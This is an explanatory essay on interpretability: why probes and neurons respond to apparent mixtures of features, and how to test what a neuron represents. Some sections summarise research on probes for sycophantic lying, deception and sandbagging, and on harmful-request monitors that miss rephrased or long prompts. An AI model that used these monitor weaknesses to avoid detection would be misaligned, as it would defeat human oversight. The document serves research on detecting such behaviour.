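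At layer 7, a direction that flips with "not" accounted for 38% of the variation related to truth, and a direction that ignores "not" accounted for about 10%. By layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and deeper in the network the direction that ignores "not" dominated. Earlier research that found truth occupies two dimensions had looked only at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional result reflects a stage of the model's processing rather than how it represents truth in general.

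Other failures persisted in later layers. The researchers trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which can be checked without counting, by asking whether both cities are in France. On similar statements about five cities, this probe had an AUROC of 0.57, while a probe trained on five-city statements reached 0.82. The model's activations therefore contained information about which five-city statements were true, but the first probe's direction captured little of it. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The harder statements are also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

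Truth directions can change even when only the instructions given to the model change. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those found without the question. At some layers, a probe trained without the question did much worse on prompts that included it. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) finds more generally that truth probes get worse when statements are presented in superficially different ways, even for models that usually answer correctly.

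### Truth and deception in new settings

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested truth probes on a wider range of material, mainly using the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3. They covered five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four, but its AUROC was only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying.

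One was sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the researchers counted a true statement as a lie because it broke the user's expectation. With these labels, a perfect detector of literal falsehood would have an AUROC of 0 and a perfect detector of broken expectations would have an AUROC of 1, so a score of 0.55 fits neither. Probes trained on the inverted data scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, which suggests that they had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

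How well a probe transfers to a new dataset can also change when developers train the model further. In Llama models that had not yet been trained as chat assistants, probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

Ying and colleagues could predict how well a probe would transfer from one dataset to another almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). They compared its direction w_A with the direction w_B of a probe trained on the target data, using

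w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the target data. The ordinary angle between the directions predicted transfer much less well (R² = 0.56), because it gives equal weight to dimensions along which the activations hardly vary. This result is less surprising than it looks. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. Since the target probe gets nearly every example right, a probe whose scores agree with it must also do well. Computing the formula requires labelled target data, so it can explain a failure to transfer but can't warn of one on data nobody has labelled.

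A probe for deception can fail on a new dataset even when the activations contain the information it needs. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They then restricted the activations to the 100 directions along which the role-playing data varied most. Probes trained on the other three datasets using only these directions scored between 0.869 and 0.950.

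The source probe had therefore given too much weight to the wrong directions. When the researchers used labelled target examples to select 8 to 15 of the 100 directions, but still trained the probe only on role-playing, the probe scored 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset and 0.832 on sandbagging. These figures are upper limits, since in practice nobody would have the target labels.

As a more realistic alternative, Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe each direction from its highest- and lowest-scoring examples and to judge how well it would generalise. Using the 19 directions the model rated highest raised the score on insider trading from 0.706 to 0.881, but on sandbagging only from 0.606 to 0.662. The directions the original probe relied on most seemed to represent details specific to role-playing. Yoo and Skapars did not test these interpretations by changing the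 activations.

### Harmful requests

When a probe is trained to detect harmful requests, the label can easily coincide with the source of the data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, as earlier researchers had done. The probes classified more than 98% of new prompts from the same collections correctly, but they detected between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two other harmful collections, depending on the model and the training data.

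With only two collections, any difference between them can predict the label. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found that a linear classifier can use embeddings to tell corpora apart, and a probe for harmfulness may be doing the same. In some of these experiments, the harmful prompts were questions and the harmless ones were mostly instructions. A probe that had learned this difference would classify a harmful instruction as harmless.

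Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing only the dangerous words in harmful prompts, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. Rewording the harmless versions raised accuracy to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had relied heavily on phrasing. They also reacted to single words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of innocent questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

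A much simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases was also usually more than 95% accurate on the familiar collections, so high accuracy there is no evidence that a probe detects anything deeper than vocabulary. When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time.

A change in prompt length can cause similar failures. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe trained on short prompts missed 13.7% of short harmful prompts but 99.1% of long ones, in which computer code surrounded the request. This probe averages its score over all tokens, so a 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt gets only 1/9,000 of the weight.

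The direction itself did much better than this figure suggests. Kramár and colleagues also took a running average of the same linear probe's readings, giving most weight to recent tokens, and scored each prompt by the highest value. This missed only 1.7% of long harmful prompts, although it also flagged 13.6% of long harmless ones. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 87.9% of long harmful prompts when trained on short data, but 1.3% when its training included long prompts. So a poor result on new data may come from how a probe combines its readings, not from what the direction means.

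### What successful training sets had in common

Some of the probes that transferred best were trained on a narrow range of subjects. Marks and Tegmark trained some probes only on sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" and "Sixty-one is smaller than fifty-four", with numbers between 51 and 99. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, these probes were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. A "larger" sentence is true when the first number is greater, and a "smaller" sentence is true when it is less, so neither the order of the numbers nor the word "larger" could predict the label across the whole training set.

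In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, and the other combinations of training and test subjects gave the same result. But each subject had only 12 facts, and all the lies followed one template, which the researchers acknowledge the probe may have learned. Success on a new subject shows that the probe doesn't depend on the subject, but the probe may still depend on another feature that all three datasets share.

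It therefore helps to vary the properties that might otherwise match the label, such as the word "not", the phrasing, the length of the prompt or the user's expectations. Since nobody can list all of these in advance, many researchers combine as many datasets as they can. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new ones, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. Their own probe, trained on every kind of truth and lying at once, did well on all of them.

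However, that result comes from new examples of kinds the probe had already seen. It shows that one direction can detect all these kinds, but not that they share a property. If a model represented sycophantic lies along one direction and factual errors along a perpendicular one, the sum of the two would detect both. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility, and their data contain directions that work for one kind of truth and are nearly useless for the others. Similarly, the sum of a circle direction and a square direction detects both shapes in any collection of images, whether or not the network represents anything they have in common.

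## What would make a shared dimension a concept, and must it be a human one?

A neuron can detect circles and squares reliably, and we may still hesitate to call "circle or square" a concept. The answer depends on what we expect of a concept, and discussions of neural networks often run three standards together:

- People have a word for it.
- It keeps predicting when the data change.
- The network uses it as one thing, so later layers respond in the same way whichever shape caused the activation.

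Suppose a network controls a robot that fits tiles into slots. Some slots are turned by 90 degrees, and the network must decide which tiles the robot has to turn to fit them. Circles and squares never need turning, but triangles do. Each of the three neurons below would let the network get every training image right.

| What the neuron responds to | Do people have a word for it? | Does it keep predicting which tiles need turning? | Is it used as one thing? |
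|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes that look the same after a quarter turn | Not an everyday one | Yes, even for a new tile shaped like a plus sign | Yes |
| A dark border, which only the circles and squares have in training | Yes | No, because new triangles may have one too | Yes |
| Circles (positive activation) and squares (negative activation) | Not for the pair | Only for circles and squares | No, later layers read the two shapes separately |

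The quarter-turn neuron is the strongest candidate for representing a concept, although few people have a word for the property it responds to. The dark-border neuron shows that "keeps predicting" can mean two things. The label "dark border" correctly predicts this neuron's activation on any set of images, which is what a researcher wants from a label. But the robot needs the activation to predict which tiles need turning, and it no longer does.

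### Dog heads and car fronts

It is often hard to tell whether a network uses a dimension to represent one thing. In one online discussion, two commenters disagreed about a neuron that responds to both dog heads and car fronts because the two never appear together in the training data. One argued that they are "the same thing" to the network, which has not learned to distinguish them and would fail on images containing both. The other replied that the network must distinguish them, because it can reconstruct each one when it appears alone.

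The first commenter then asked how a later layer could do this from a single number that rises with either feature. The answer was that the number doesn't have to rise with both. Let X be the strength of a dog head and Y the strength of a car front. Every image contains exactly one of them, with a strength drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other strength is 0. Choose a large number μ and let the activation be

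Z = X + μ for a dog head, and Z = Y − μ for a car front.

The decoder decodes a positive Z as a dog head of strength Z − μ and a negative Z as a car front of strength Z + μ. With μ = 5, a dog head of strength 0.7 gives Z = 5.7 and a car front of strength −0.4 gives Z = −5.4, and the decoder recovers both. It confuses the two only when a dog head's strength is below −5 or a car front's is above 5, which happens in about one in 3.5 million images.

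The code fails when a dog head and a car front are both present. If their contributions add, the two shifts cancel and Z is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The decoder then outputs a dog head of strength −4.7 and no car front.

Adding 10 to every activation would put car fronts near 5 and dog heads near 15. Both would then activate the neuron strongly, and a later layer could still tell them apart from this neuron alone. This is impossible if each feature adds its strength times a fixed weight, as in the earlier toy models. A researcher who looked only at the highest activations would see only dog heads.

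The first commenter accepted the example and changed the claim to say that the network has a concept people have no short description for, something like "presence of dog heads or car fronts". Neither commenter knew of a network in practical use with this exact code.

They still disagreed about how general such a concept could be. The first commenter expected a generally intelligent system to need features it can combine freely, because a person can plan to drive a car on the moon even though cars are usually on roads. The other pointed out that some features exclude each other in any dataset. For example, a word in a sentence can't be both a noun and a verb. A dog head and a car front, however, can appear in the same photo if a dog stands in front of a parked car.

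The encoding shows that a later layer could separate dog heads from car fronts, but not that any layer does. One later neuron might respond only when Z is positive, and another whenever Z is far from zero. The first would distinguish dog heads from car fronts and the second would not, so whether the dimension represents one category or two can depend on which part of the network uses it.

### A concept the researcher lacks

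A neuron may also look like a mixture because the person studying it doesn't know the relevant concept. A network that monitors containers of gas might have a direction for entropy, which roughly measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what we observe. A researcher who has never studied thermodynamics sees the direction's value rise when a container gets warmer and when two different gases mix at a constant temperature. The researcher concludes that the direction combines two unrelated features, warmth and mixing.

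Entropy relates heating and mixing by an exact amount. Heating one mole of a gas such as helium in a closed container from temperature T₁ to T₂ raises its entropy by 1.5R ln(T₂/T₁), where R is the gas constant. Mixing half a mole each of two such gases at equal temperature and pressure raises it by R ln 2. If the direction represents entropy, this mixing should change its value as much as heating one mole from 300 to 476 kelvin. We would have no reason to expect the two changes to match if the network had merely packed warmth and mixing into one direction.

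Entropy also lets a researcher predict the result of an experiment they haven't tried. If one mole of gas doubles its volume by expanding into an empty container, its entropy rises by R ln 2 again, although it has neither warmed up nor mixed with anything. The plus-shaped tile is the same kind of test for circles and squares. But someone has to think of the right test, and a researcher without the concept may not.

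### Reading "red" from a network with no red feature

The opposite mistake is to attribute to the network a familiar concept it doesn't have. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses neuroscientist Simon Thorpe's examples of how neurons might represent coloured shapes. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, making sixteen combinations, and each neuron is either on or off.

In a local code, every combination of color and shape has its own neuron, such as one for red circles and another for red squares. A probe can detect red perfectly by adding up the four neurons for red shapes. Yet Olah doesn't think we should describe this code as having a "red" feature, since only the probe combines those neurons.

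A linear probe's success means particularly little with a local code, because the probe can pick out any group of combinations. Sixteen combinations form 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible groups, and the probe can pick out "red circle or blue square" as easily as "red". But the probe for red misses a new shape, such as a red pentagon, because the local code has no neuron for it.

In a compositional code, each colour and each shape has its own neuron, eight in all. The neuron for red can respond to a red pentagon even though no neuron represents pentagons. But a later neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold can no longer pick out arbitrary groups of coloured shapes. Olah's example is a neuron that responds to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. The weights for black and circle would have to add up to more than the threshold,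 and so would those for white and triangle. The weights for black and triangle would have to add up to less than the threshold, and so would those for white and circle. This is impossible because each pair of sums has the same total, the sum of all four weights.

A dense code numbers the combinations in binary, as Chan's code does for 32 inputs, and needs only four neurons. A linear probe can then make only 1,882 of the 65,536 possible divisions of the combinations into two groups. If the numbering is arbitrary, the probe will usually fail to separate red shapes from the rest, although the four neurons together identify every red shape.

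Thorpe also describes a mixed code, in which colours share neurons with other colours and shapes share neurons with other shapes. Green might turn on neurons A and B, while a square might turn on D and E. Neuron A also responds to another colour, but Olah finds it more natural to look for features in combinations of neurons, such as A + B for green. In this code, "circle or square" could be an accurate label for a single neuron even though the network has separate features for circles and squares.

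Concepts that combine freely take up more of a network's capacity. Four binary neurons have sixteen possible states, so they can represent sixteen items if only one occurs at a time, but only four features if any combination may occur. Olah describes composition and superposition as competing uses of the same space, and the two commenters were in effect arguing about how much of each a capable network needs.

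### When is a square a mistake?

If a neuron responds to every circle and to a few squares, we might call it a circle neuron that makes mistakes. Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to justify such a description. On a simple causal theory, a mental symbol represents whatever causes it. Fodor (1984) describes the problem with this in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*. Horses cause the symbol for "horse", but so does a cow on a dark night. The symbol therefore correlates better with "horse or cow on a dark night" than with "horse", so on a causal theory it should have the longer meaning. But then someone who sees the cow and thinks "horse" has made no mistake.

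Neuron labels have the same problem. If a neuron responds to all circles, and to squares only in dim light, then the label "circle, or square in dim light" fits its activations perfectly. If a label only has to fit the activations, we can remove every apparent error by making the label longer.

In 1981, the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a symbol's meaning comes from what caused it during learning, so a later use with a different cause can be wrong. Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. That objection has little force for a network whose weights stay fixed after training, but another one applies. Suppose the training images contained circles but no squares, and a square activates the neuron afterwards. The square would presumably have activated it at the end of training too, so the network had already learned to respond to both shapes.

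Fodor rejects the answer that a teacher would have corrected the response to squares, because it explains meaning by the teacher's intentions, and a causal theory is supposed to explain meaning without anyone's intentions. An engineer can rely on the training labels, but those specify what a network should output, not what its hidden neurons should respond to. Nobody decided what neuron 563 in CLIP should respond to, for example.

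We can also define mistakes by function. A voltmeter that reads zero because its terminals are corroded is wrong, since it is for measuring voltage. Fodor contrasts this with a coin in his pocket, whose diameter depends on both the air temperature and his body temperature. The coin isn't for measuring either, so we have no reason to call one influence the signal and the other an error.

We could say that a neuron's function is whatever it does that reduces the training loss. If its response to circles helps the network and its response to squares only adds interference, the response to squares is an error. If both responses help, as in packing, the neuron has two functions. This definition doesn't settle the case of a shortcut. If every circle and square in training has a dark border, and nothing else does, responding to the border helps exactly as much as responding to the shapes. The Stanford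 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a similar objection about evolution. Rabbits that freeze at anything resembling a dog also escape dogs, so natural selection may not determine whether their neurons represent dogs or dog look-alikes.

Fodor's own later proposal was asymmetric dependence. Cows cause the "horse" symbol only because horses do, whereas horses would cause it even if cows did not. If neither cause depends on the other, the concept really is a disjunction, as *Covariance II*, a chapter critical of the theory, points out. For our neuron, we would ask what happens to its response to one shape when it loses its response to the other:

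- If squares stop activating it when circles do, but not the reverse, it is a circle neuron and squares are mistakes.
- If each response survives without the other, "circle or square" is the right label. We would expect this from packing.
- If each response disappears with the other, the two may depend on a common property. Fodor's theory has trouble here, because neither shape is more fundamental.

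The answer can depend on how the neuron loses a response. *Covariance II* uses the example of shrews, which people mistake for mice because they look alike. If a mouse-like appearance stopped causing the "mouse" symbol, neither animal would cause it. If people learned to tell the two apart, only shrews would stop causing it. If a disease disfigured all mice, only mice would stop causing it. Similarly, cutting a neuron's incoming weights could remove its responses to both shapes, while changing an earlier layer could remove just one.

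In *Naturalizing Content*, Boghossian argues that asymmetric dependence also requires a possible situation in which only horses cause the symbol. Fodor had criticised other theories for assuming such situations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no attempt to separate the causes that determine meaning from other causes has won general agreement.

### Grue and dark borders

Even with an agreed account of mistakes, we would need to know which descriptions allow us to generalise. In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem with the word "grue". Things examined before some time t are grue if they are green, and all other things are grue if they are blue. If t is still in the future, every green emerald examined so far is also grue. The evidence so far therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first predicts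 that emeralds first examined after t will be green, and the second predicts that they will be blue.

"Circle or square" and "dark border" are like "green" and "grue" when they agree on every training image. The objection that "grue" has a more complicated definition depends on the words we start with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. Rotating a network's features has a similar effect. If one neuron tracks circle plus square and another tracks circle minus square, then "circle" is the compound feature, half the sum of the two.

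Goodman's solution was to prefer the more entrenched word. "Green" is better because people have used it in many more successful predictions. By this standard, "circle" is better than "circle or square". But the standard favours existing human vocabulary, and would have counted against "entropy" when physicists first introduced the word.

In 1975 Frank Jackson argued that we can generalise from any predicate if we also consider what the examined things would have been like had we not examined them. The emeralds would still have been green, but not grue. Similarly, the squares that activated the dark-border neuron in training would not have done so with light borders, so we shouldn't expect squares in general to activate it. Jackson's condition tests whether the response depended on something peculiar to the examples we looked at, and doesn't rule out "circle or square" as such.

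Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometric answer. *Induction, Conceptual Spaces and Ai* (2022) traces the difficulty to theories that define all inductive rules in terms of a fixed language. Gärdenfors represents similarity as distance in a space and suggests that natural concepts are convex regions, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. Green, for example, is convex in a space of hue, saturation and brightness.

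To apply this to "circle or square", we could gradually round the corners of a square until it becomes a circle. A neuron's responses cover a convex region along this path if it responds throughout, but not if it responds only at the two ends. If we instead order shapes by their number of sides, pentagons and hexagons lie between squares and circles, and a neuron for shapes with quarter-turn symmetry shouldn't respond to either. That neuron fails the convexity test on this scale despite tracking a real property, so the result depends on which dimensions we choose. Scholz (2023), in *Conceptual Spaces*, questions the convexity solution and stresses that Goodman's riddle raises the larger problem of what justifies our inferences.

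### Useful patterns that people don't see

Image classifiers rely on some patterns for which people have no words. Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), using small photographs from ten classes, such as dogs and cats. They chose a random target class for each photograph, changed its pixels slightly so that a trained network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. Most of the new labels looked wrong to people.

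A new network trained only on these photographs correctly classified about 63% of unaltered test images, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, the target was always the next class in a fixed list, so a network relying on the visible content would consistently choose the wrong class, yet accuracy was still about 44%. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and help predict their classes.

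These patterns predict well on new photographs from the same collection, but someone who deliberately alters an image can easily reverse them. A neuron that responds to one of them might seem to mix dogs, cars and ships at random. It would then lack a label only because people can't see the pattern these images share.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020) that such patterns may be artefacts of how networks process images. He compares them to lens flare, which comes from light interacting with a camera. Someone who understands flare can use it to work out where the sun is, even though the flare is not an object in the scene. An artefact can therefore be informative, and whether to remove it or use it depends on how well we understand its origin.

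Circles and squares could share a neuron because a network's early layers happen to turn small drawings of both into similar patterns. "Circle or square" might then predict the neuron's activation on many new datasets, since all the images pass through the same early layers. A different network might not turn the two shapes into similar patterns.

### Comparing network and human dimensions

In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Mahner and colleagues (2025) measured how closely a network's dimensions match those people use. They used a task in which people see three objects and choose the odd one out, and derived the network's choices from the similarity of its activations. They then used the same method to find a small set of dimensions that explained people's choices and another that explained the network's.

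The network's dimensions included visual properties, such as colour and texture, and semantic ones, such as the kind of object. Visual properties dominated, much more than they do in people. Many of the network's dimensions seemed easy to interpret, but comparing them directly with the human dimensions showed substantial differences. So a dimension can look like a familiar concept without ordering objects as people would.

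Du and colleagues (2025) found a closer match in *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from language models, including some that could process images, and used them to derive 66 dimensions for 1,854 objects. The dimensions were interpretable, and the objects formed clusters similar to those in human judgements.

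The two results are not directly comparable because Mahner and colleagues derived choices from an image classifier's activations, while Du and colleagues analysed the answers that language models gave. Those models had learned from a great deal of human writing, so it isn't surprising that they grouped objects much as people do. We can't tell from their answers whether any single direction inside the models corresponds to one of the 66 dimensions. A system can sort objects by colour without having a feature for red, as Thorpe's local code illustrates.

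## What can be learned by changing the inputs or retraining the network?

Suppose a neuron activates strongly for circles and squares. In the training images, every circle and square was red, and no other shape was. A researcher can test the network on images that break this pattern, such as a blue circle or a red triangle. They can also train new networks and see whether a similar neuron appears. The five explanations for the shared response predict different results.

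The predictions depend on the details, so we use a specific version of each explanation. We assume that the shared property is quarter-turn symmetry and the shortcut is the colour red. For both packing and an initialisation accident, we assume the network has separate features for circles and squares, and both strongly activate the neuron. For the test-set artefact, we assume the neuron responds to large objects and the researcher happened to draw circles and squares larger than the other shapes.

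| Test | Shared property | Shortcut | Packing | Initialisation accident | Test-set artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | High | Low | High | High | High if large |
| Red triangle | Low | High | Low | Low | High if large |
| Long blue ellipse | Low | Low | Some activation if it resembles a circle | Some activation if it resembles a circle | High if large |
| New random start | Circle and square together again | Circle and square together again | Partners often change | Partners nearly always change | Large-object neuron again |
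| Retraining on recoloured data | Still responds to both shapes | No longer favours the two shapes | Shapes may still share | Shapes may still share | Still responds to large objects |

Testing only a blue circle can be misleading, because if the network has only seen red circles, its circle feature may depend partly on colour. A blue circle will then activate the neuron weakly even if the real explanation is packing. Testing a red triangle as well helps, because it should activate a neuron that responds to red but not one that packs "red circle" with "red square".

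Testing both shapes in both colours is better still. Suppose the activations are 1.0 for a red circle, 0.7 for a blue circle, 0.4 for a red triangle and 0.1 for a blue triangle. Changing a triangle to a circle adds 0.6 in either colour, and changing blue to red adds 0.3 for either shape, so shape contributes twice as much as colour. Someone who had only red circles and blue triangles would see a difference of 0.9 and couldn't tell how much of it came from each property. A set of drawings with one object each would be enough to run this test on neuron 563 in CLIP, which seemed to respond to squares, circles and pink.

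A plus sign separates quarter-turn symmetry from packing more cleanly than the ellipse, because it has the symmetry and resembles neither a circle nor a square. The ellipse is meant to do the same, but a slightly stretched circle is still nearly symmetrical, and a long ellipse no longer looks much like a circle. Turning the square by 45 degrees also helps, because a neuron for quarter-turn symmetry should still respond to it, while a square feature that detects horizontal and vertical edges should respond less.

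Retraining with more neurons can distinguish packing from an initialisation accident, because it takes far fewer extra neurons to reduce packing than to make accidents rare. None of the new images can distinguish them, since two unrelated features share the neuron in both cases.

### Cats, cars and sleekness

A neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 is probably the best-known example of one that responds to an apparently arbitrary mixture. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Their main evidence is feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an image to maximise a neuron's activation. The resulting images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They concluded that the neuron responds to each of these and not to "some subtle shared feature".

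Everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation, so the method gives good evidence that parts of cats and parts of cars each activate the neuron. It gives weaker evidence that cats and cars have nothing relevant in common. Testing that requires proposing a common property and checking whether other things with that property activate the neuron. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety, uses the example of sleekness. If the neuron represented sleekness, snakes and ferrets should activate it too. The site reports that in experiments like this on similar neurons, only cats and cars activated them, but it does not identify the experiments.

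If snakes and ferrets clearly failed to activate the neuron, that would rule out only sleekness as the shared property. Cat faces and car fronts also both have two shiny round parts side by side, and we could test that property with images of an owl's face or a pair of lamps. It doesn't explain the response to cat legs, though, so it is probably wrong as well. Each property we rule out makes it more likely, but doesn't prove, that the neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated features.

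Olah and colleagues tested another group of InceptionV1 neurons, which respond to curves, much more thoroughly. They drew artificial curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds, and found that each neuron responded only to curves near its own orientation and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. They also rotated photographs that activated one of these neurons. As the neuron's activation gradually faded, the neuron for the next orientation became more active. Rotation changes a curve's orientation but leaves almost everything else in the photograph the same, so the result is hard to explain by another property of the photographs. Still, Olah and colleagues accept that a curve neuron could also respond to something rare that none of their tests revealed.

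### Searching for a formula

Inventing a new test for every neuron takes a lot of work. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, automated part of it for the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an image classifier trained to recognise types of places. They used a collection of images in which people had marked 1,105 concepts, including objects, parts of objects and colours. For each neuron, they marked the 0.5% of image positions with the highest activations and searched for a logical formula that picked out the same positions. They scored each formula by

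positions in both sets / positions in either set

which is 1 for a perfect match. The search began with single concepts and extended the ten best formulas at each step, using AND, OR and NOT.

Longer formulas sometimes gave a neuron a more sensible label. Network Dissection, which allows only single concepts, had labelled one neuron "bullring". A formula with ten concepts showed that it responded to sports grounds in general, such as baseball fields and tennis courts, but not to football fields. The average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten.

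These scores are low. If the neuron and the formula pick out equally many positions, a score of 0.099 means that they share only 18% of those positions. Longer formulas also make it easier to fit the particular images in the search, because adding alternatives such as "or square in dim light" can make any label fit.

Mu and Andreas then inspected a random sample of 128 neurons and their formulas. They judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 40 (31%) responded to at least some unrelated ones. The meaningful neurons included 50 whose formulas joined related words, such as different kinds of tower, and 10 that responded to a special case of a concept, such as water that isn't blue.

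The other 28 are the most relevant to circles and squares. Their formulas joined words with no obvious connection, but the images had something visible in common. The formula for one neuron was "cradle or bus or fire escape", and the images showed that it responded to vertical rails. Nobody had marked vertical rails in the collection, so the search could only list some of the things that have them. Of the 68 neurons with odd-looking formulas (these 28 and the 40 mixed ones), about two in five had a common property. A search could likewise return "circle or square" because its list lacks quarter-turn symmetry.

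The figure of two in five depends on human judgement, and people sometimes see chance patterns, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did in random sentences. Researchers could check this judgement with new images. If the neuron responds to vertical rails, it should activate for a radiator or a row of railings, but not for a bus with its rails painted out.

Newer methods automate more of the process. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system for language models that groups the inputs activating a neuron by meaning, then improves its description of each group by checking it against the neuron's activations. Its descriptions predicted activations better than those of methods that describe a neuron in a single step. Such a system still needs a way to tell when two groups belong together. If it treated cradles, buses and fire escapes as separate meanings, it could describe each group accurately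 and still miss the rails they share.

### Clear descriptions of shortcuts

A neuron that is easy to describe may have learned a shortcut. Mu and Andreas applied the same method to a language network trained on 570,000 sentence pairs to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They searched for formulas based on common words, parts of speech and the share of words the two sentences had in common.

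Many neurons responded to simple patterns of words. One responded mainly when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second, and made the network more likely to answer "contradiction". Treating this pattern as a sign of contradiction works for "A man in a hat is working with flowers" and "Women are working with flowers", but fails for "A man and a girl are walking" and "A girl is walking", because the first sentence implies the second. Other neurons responded to verbs such as "sleeping", which happened to be common in contradictions in the training data.

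For each neuron, the researchers compared how well a formula described it with how accurate the network was when the neuron was active. The image classifier was more accurate when easily described neurons were active (r = 0.31), while the language network was less accurate, with a stronger correlation (r = −0.60). They attribute the difference to the concepts available to the search. Objects and their parts help with recognising places, but no short rule about single words can capture whether one sentence implies another, so a language neuron that fits such a rule well is probably relying on a coincidence in the data.

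A description that identifies a shortcut, such as "red" in our example, is useful when it suggests an input on which the network should fail. Mu and Andreas used their formulas this way. They inserted words or pieces of images that they expected to activate a particular neuron, and could change the network's predictions in the direction they intended.

### The same word or the same meaning

Changing two properties separately, as with the red and blue shapes, is also possible with words. Ait Hou and Hwa did this in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* to find out why neurons in language models respond to both meanings of a word such as "bank". They compared activations for pairs of sentences of four kinds:

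- the same word with the same meaning;
- the same word with different meanings, such as the two kinds of bank;
- different words with the same meaning;
- different words with different meanings.

The sentences came from a collection in which people labelled the meaning of each word. The study covered 407 words with at least two clearly different meanings, and nine language models ranging from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In all nine, the activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning.

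To measure the difference, Ait Hou and Hwa divided it by the full range of similarity, from pairs that share nothing to pairs that share both word and meaning. Suppose sharing a word adds w to the similarity, sharing a meaning adds s, and sharing both adds w + s. Their ratio is then

R = (w − s)/(w + s)

and the word's share of the total is (1 + R)/2. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from about 87% to 65%. The effects of word and meaning did roughly add up in every model, which makes this division reasonable.

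The comparison somewhat favours shared words over shared meanings, however, because two synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing. Synonyms were available for only 251 of the 407 words, but an alternative analysis without synonyms supported the result.

It is also unclear how much of the effect the models create themselves. Every language model starts with a list of numbers for each word, which is the same whatever the word means in context. In GPT-2, R was already 0.71 for these lists. It was slightly higher in the first layer, then below 0.71 from the second layer on. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude from the first layer's increase that the model doesn't simply inherit the effect from its input. But the results fit a simpler account, in which the model starts with the word's identity and gradually computes its meaning.

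Among inputs with ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs that activated neurons usually classed as polysemantic shared a word. A researcher who recorded only the meanings would miss this, just as one who recorded only shapes would miss that all the circles and squares were red.

### Ten new networks

A new random start tests whether the pairing of circles and squares is arbitrary. In the pentagon example, circle and square are neighbours in half of all runs, so the probability that they are neighbours in ten runs out of ten is

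(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024

A less consistent result is much weaker. Chance alone makes them neighbours in at least seven of ten runs about 17% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the researcher chose the pair beforehand. Usually someone notices that circles and squares share a neuron in one network and then trains others. The first network should not count, because the researcher would have noticed any pair that shared a neuron in it. That leaves nine runs and a probability of 1/512. If the researcher instead trains all ten networks and then looks for a pair that shares a neuron in every one, there are ten possible pairs, and the chance that at least one does so by accident is close to 1%.

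In a larger network, even one repeated pairing can be strong evidence against chance. If 100 interchangeable features share neurons in pairs, circle has 99 possible partners, so a second network has about a 1% chance of pairing it with square again.

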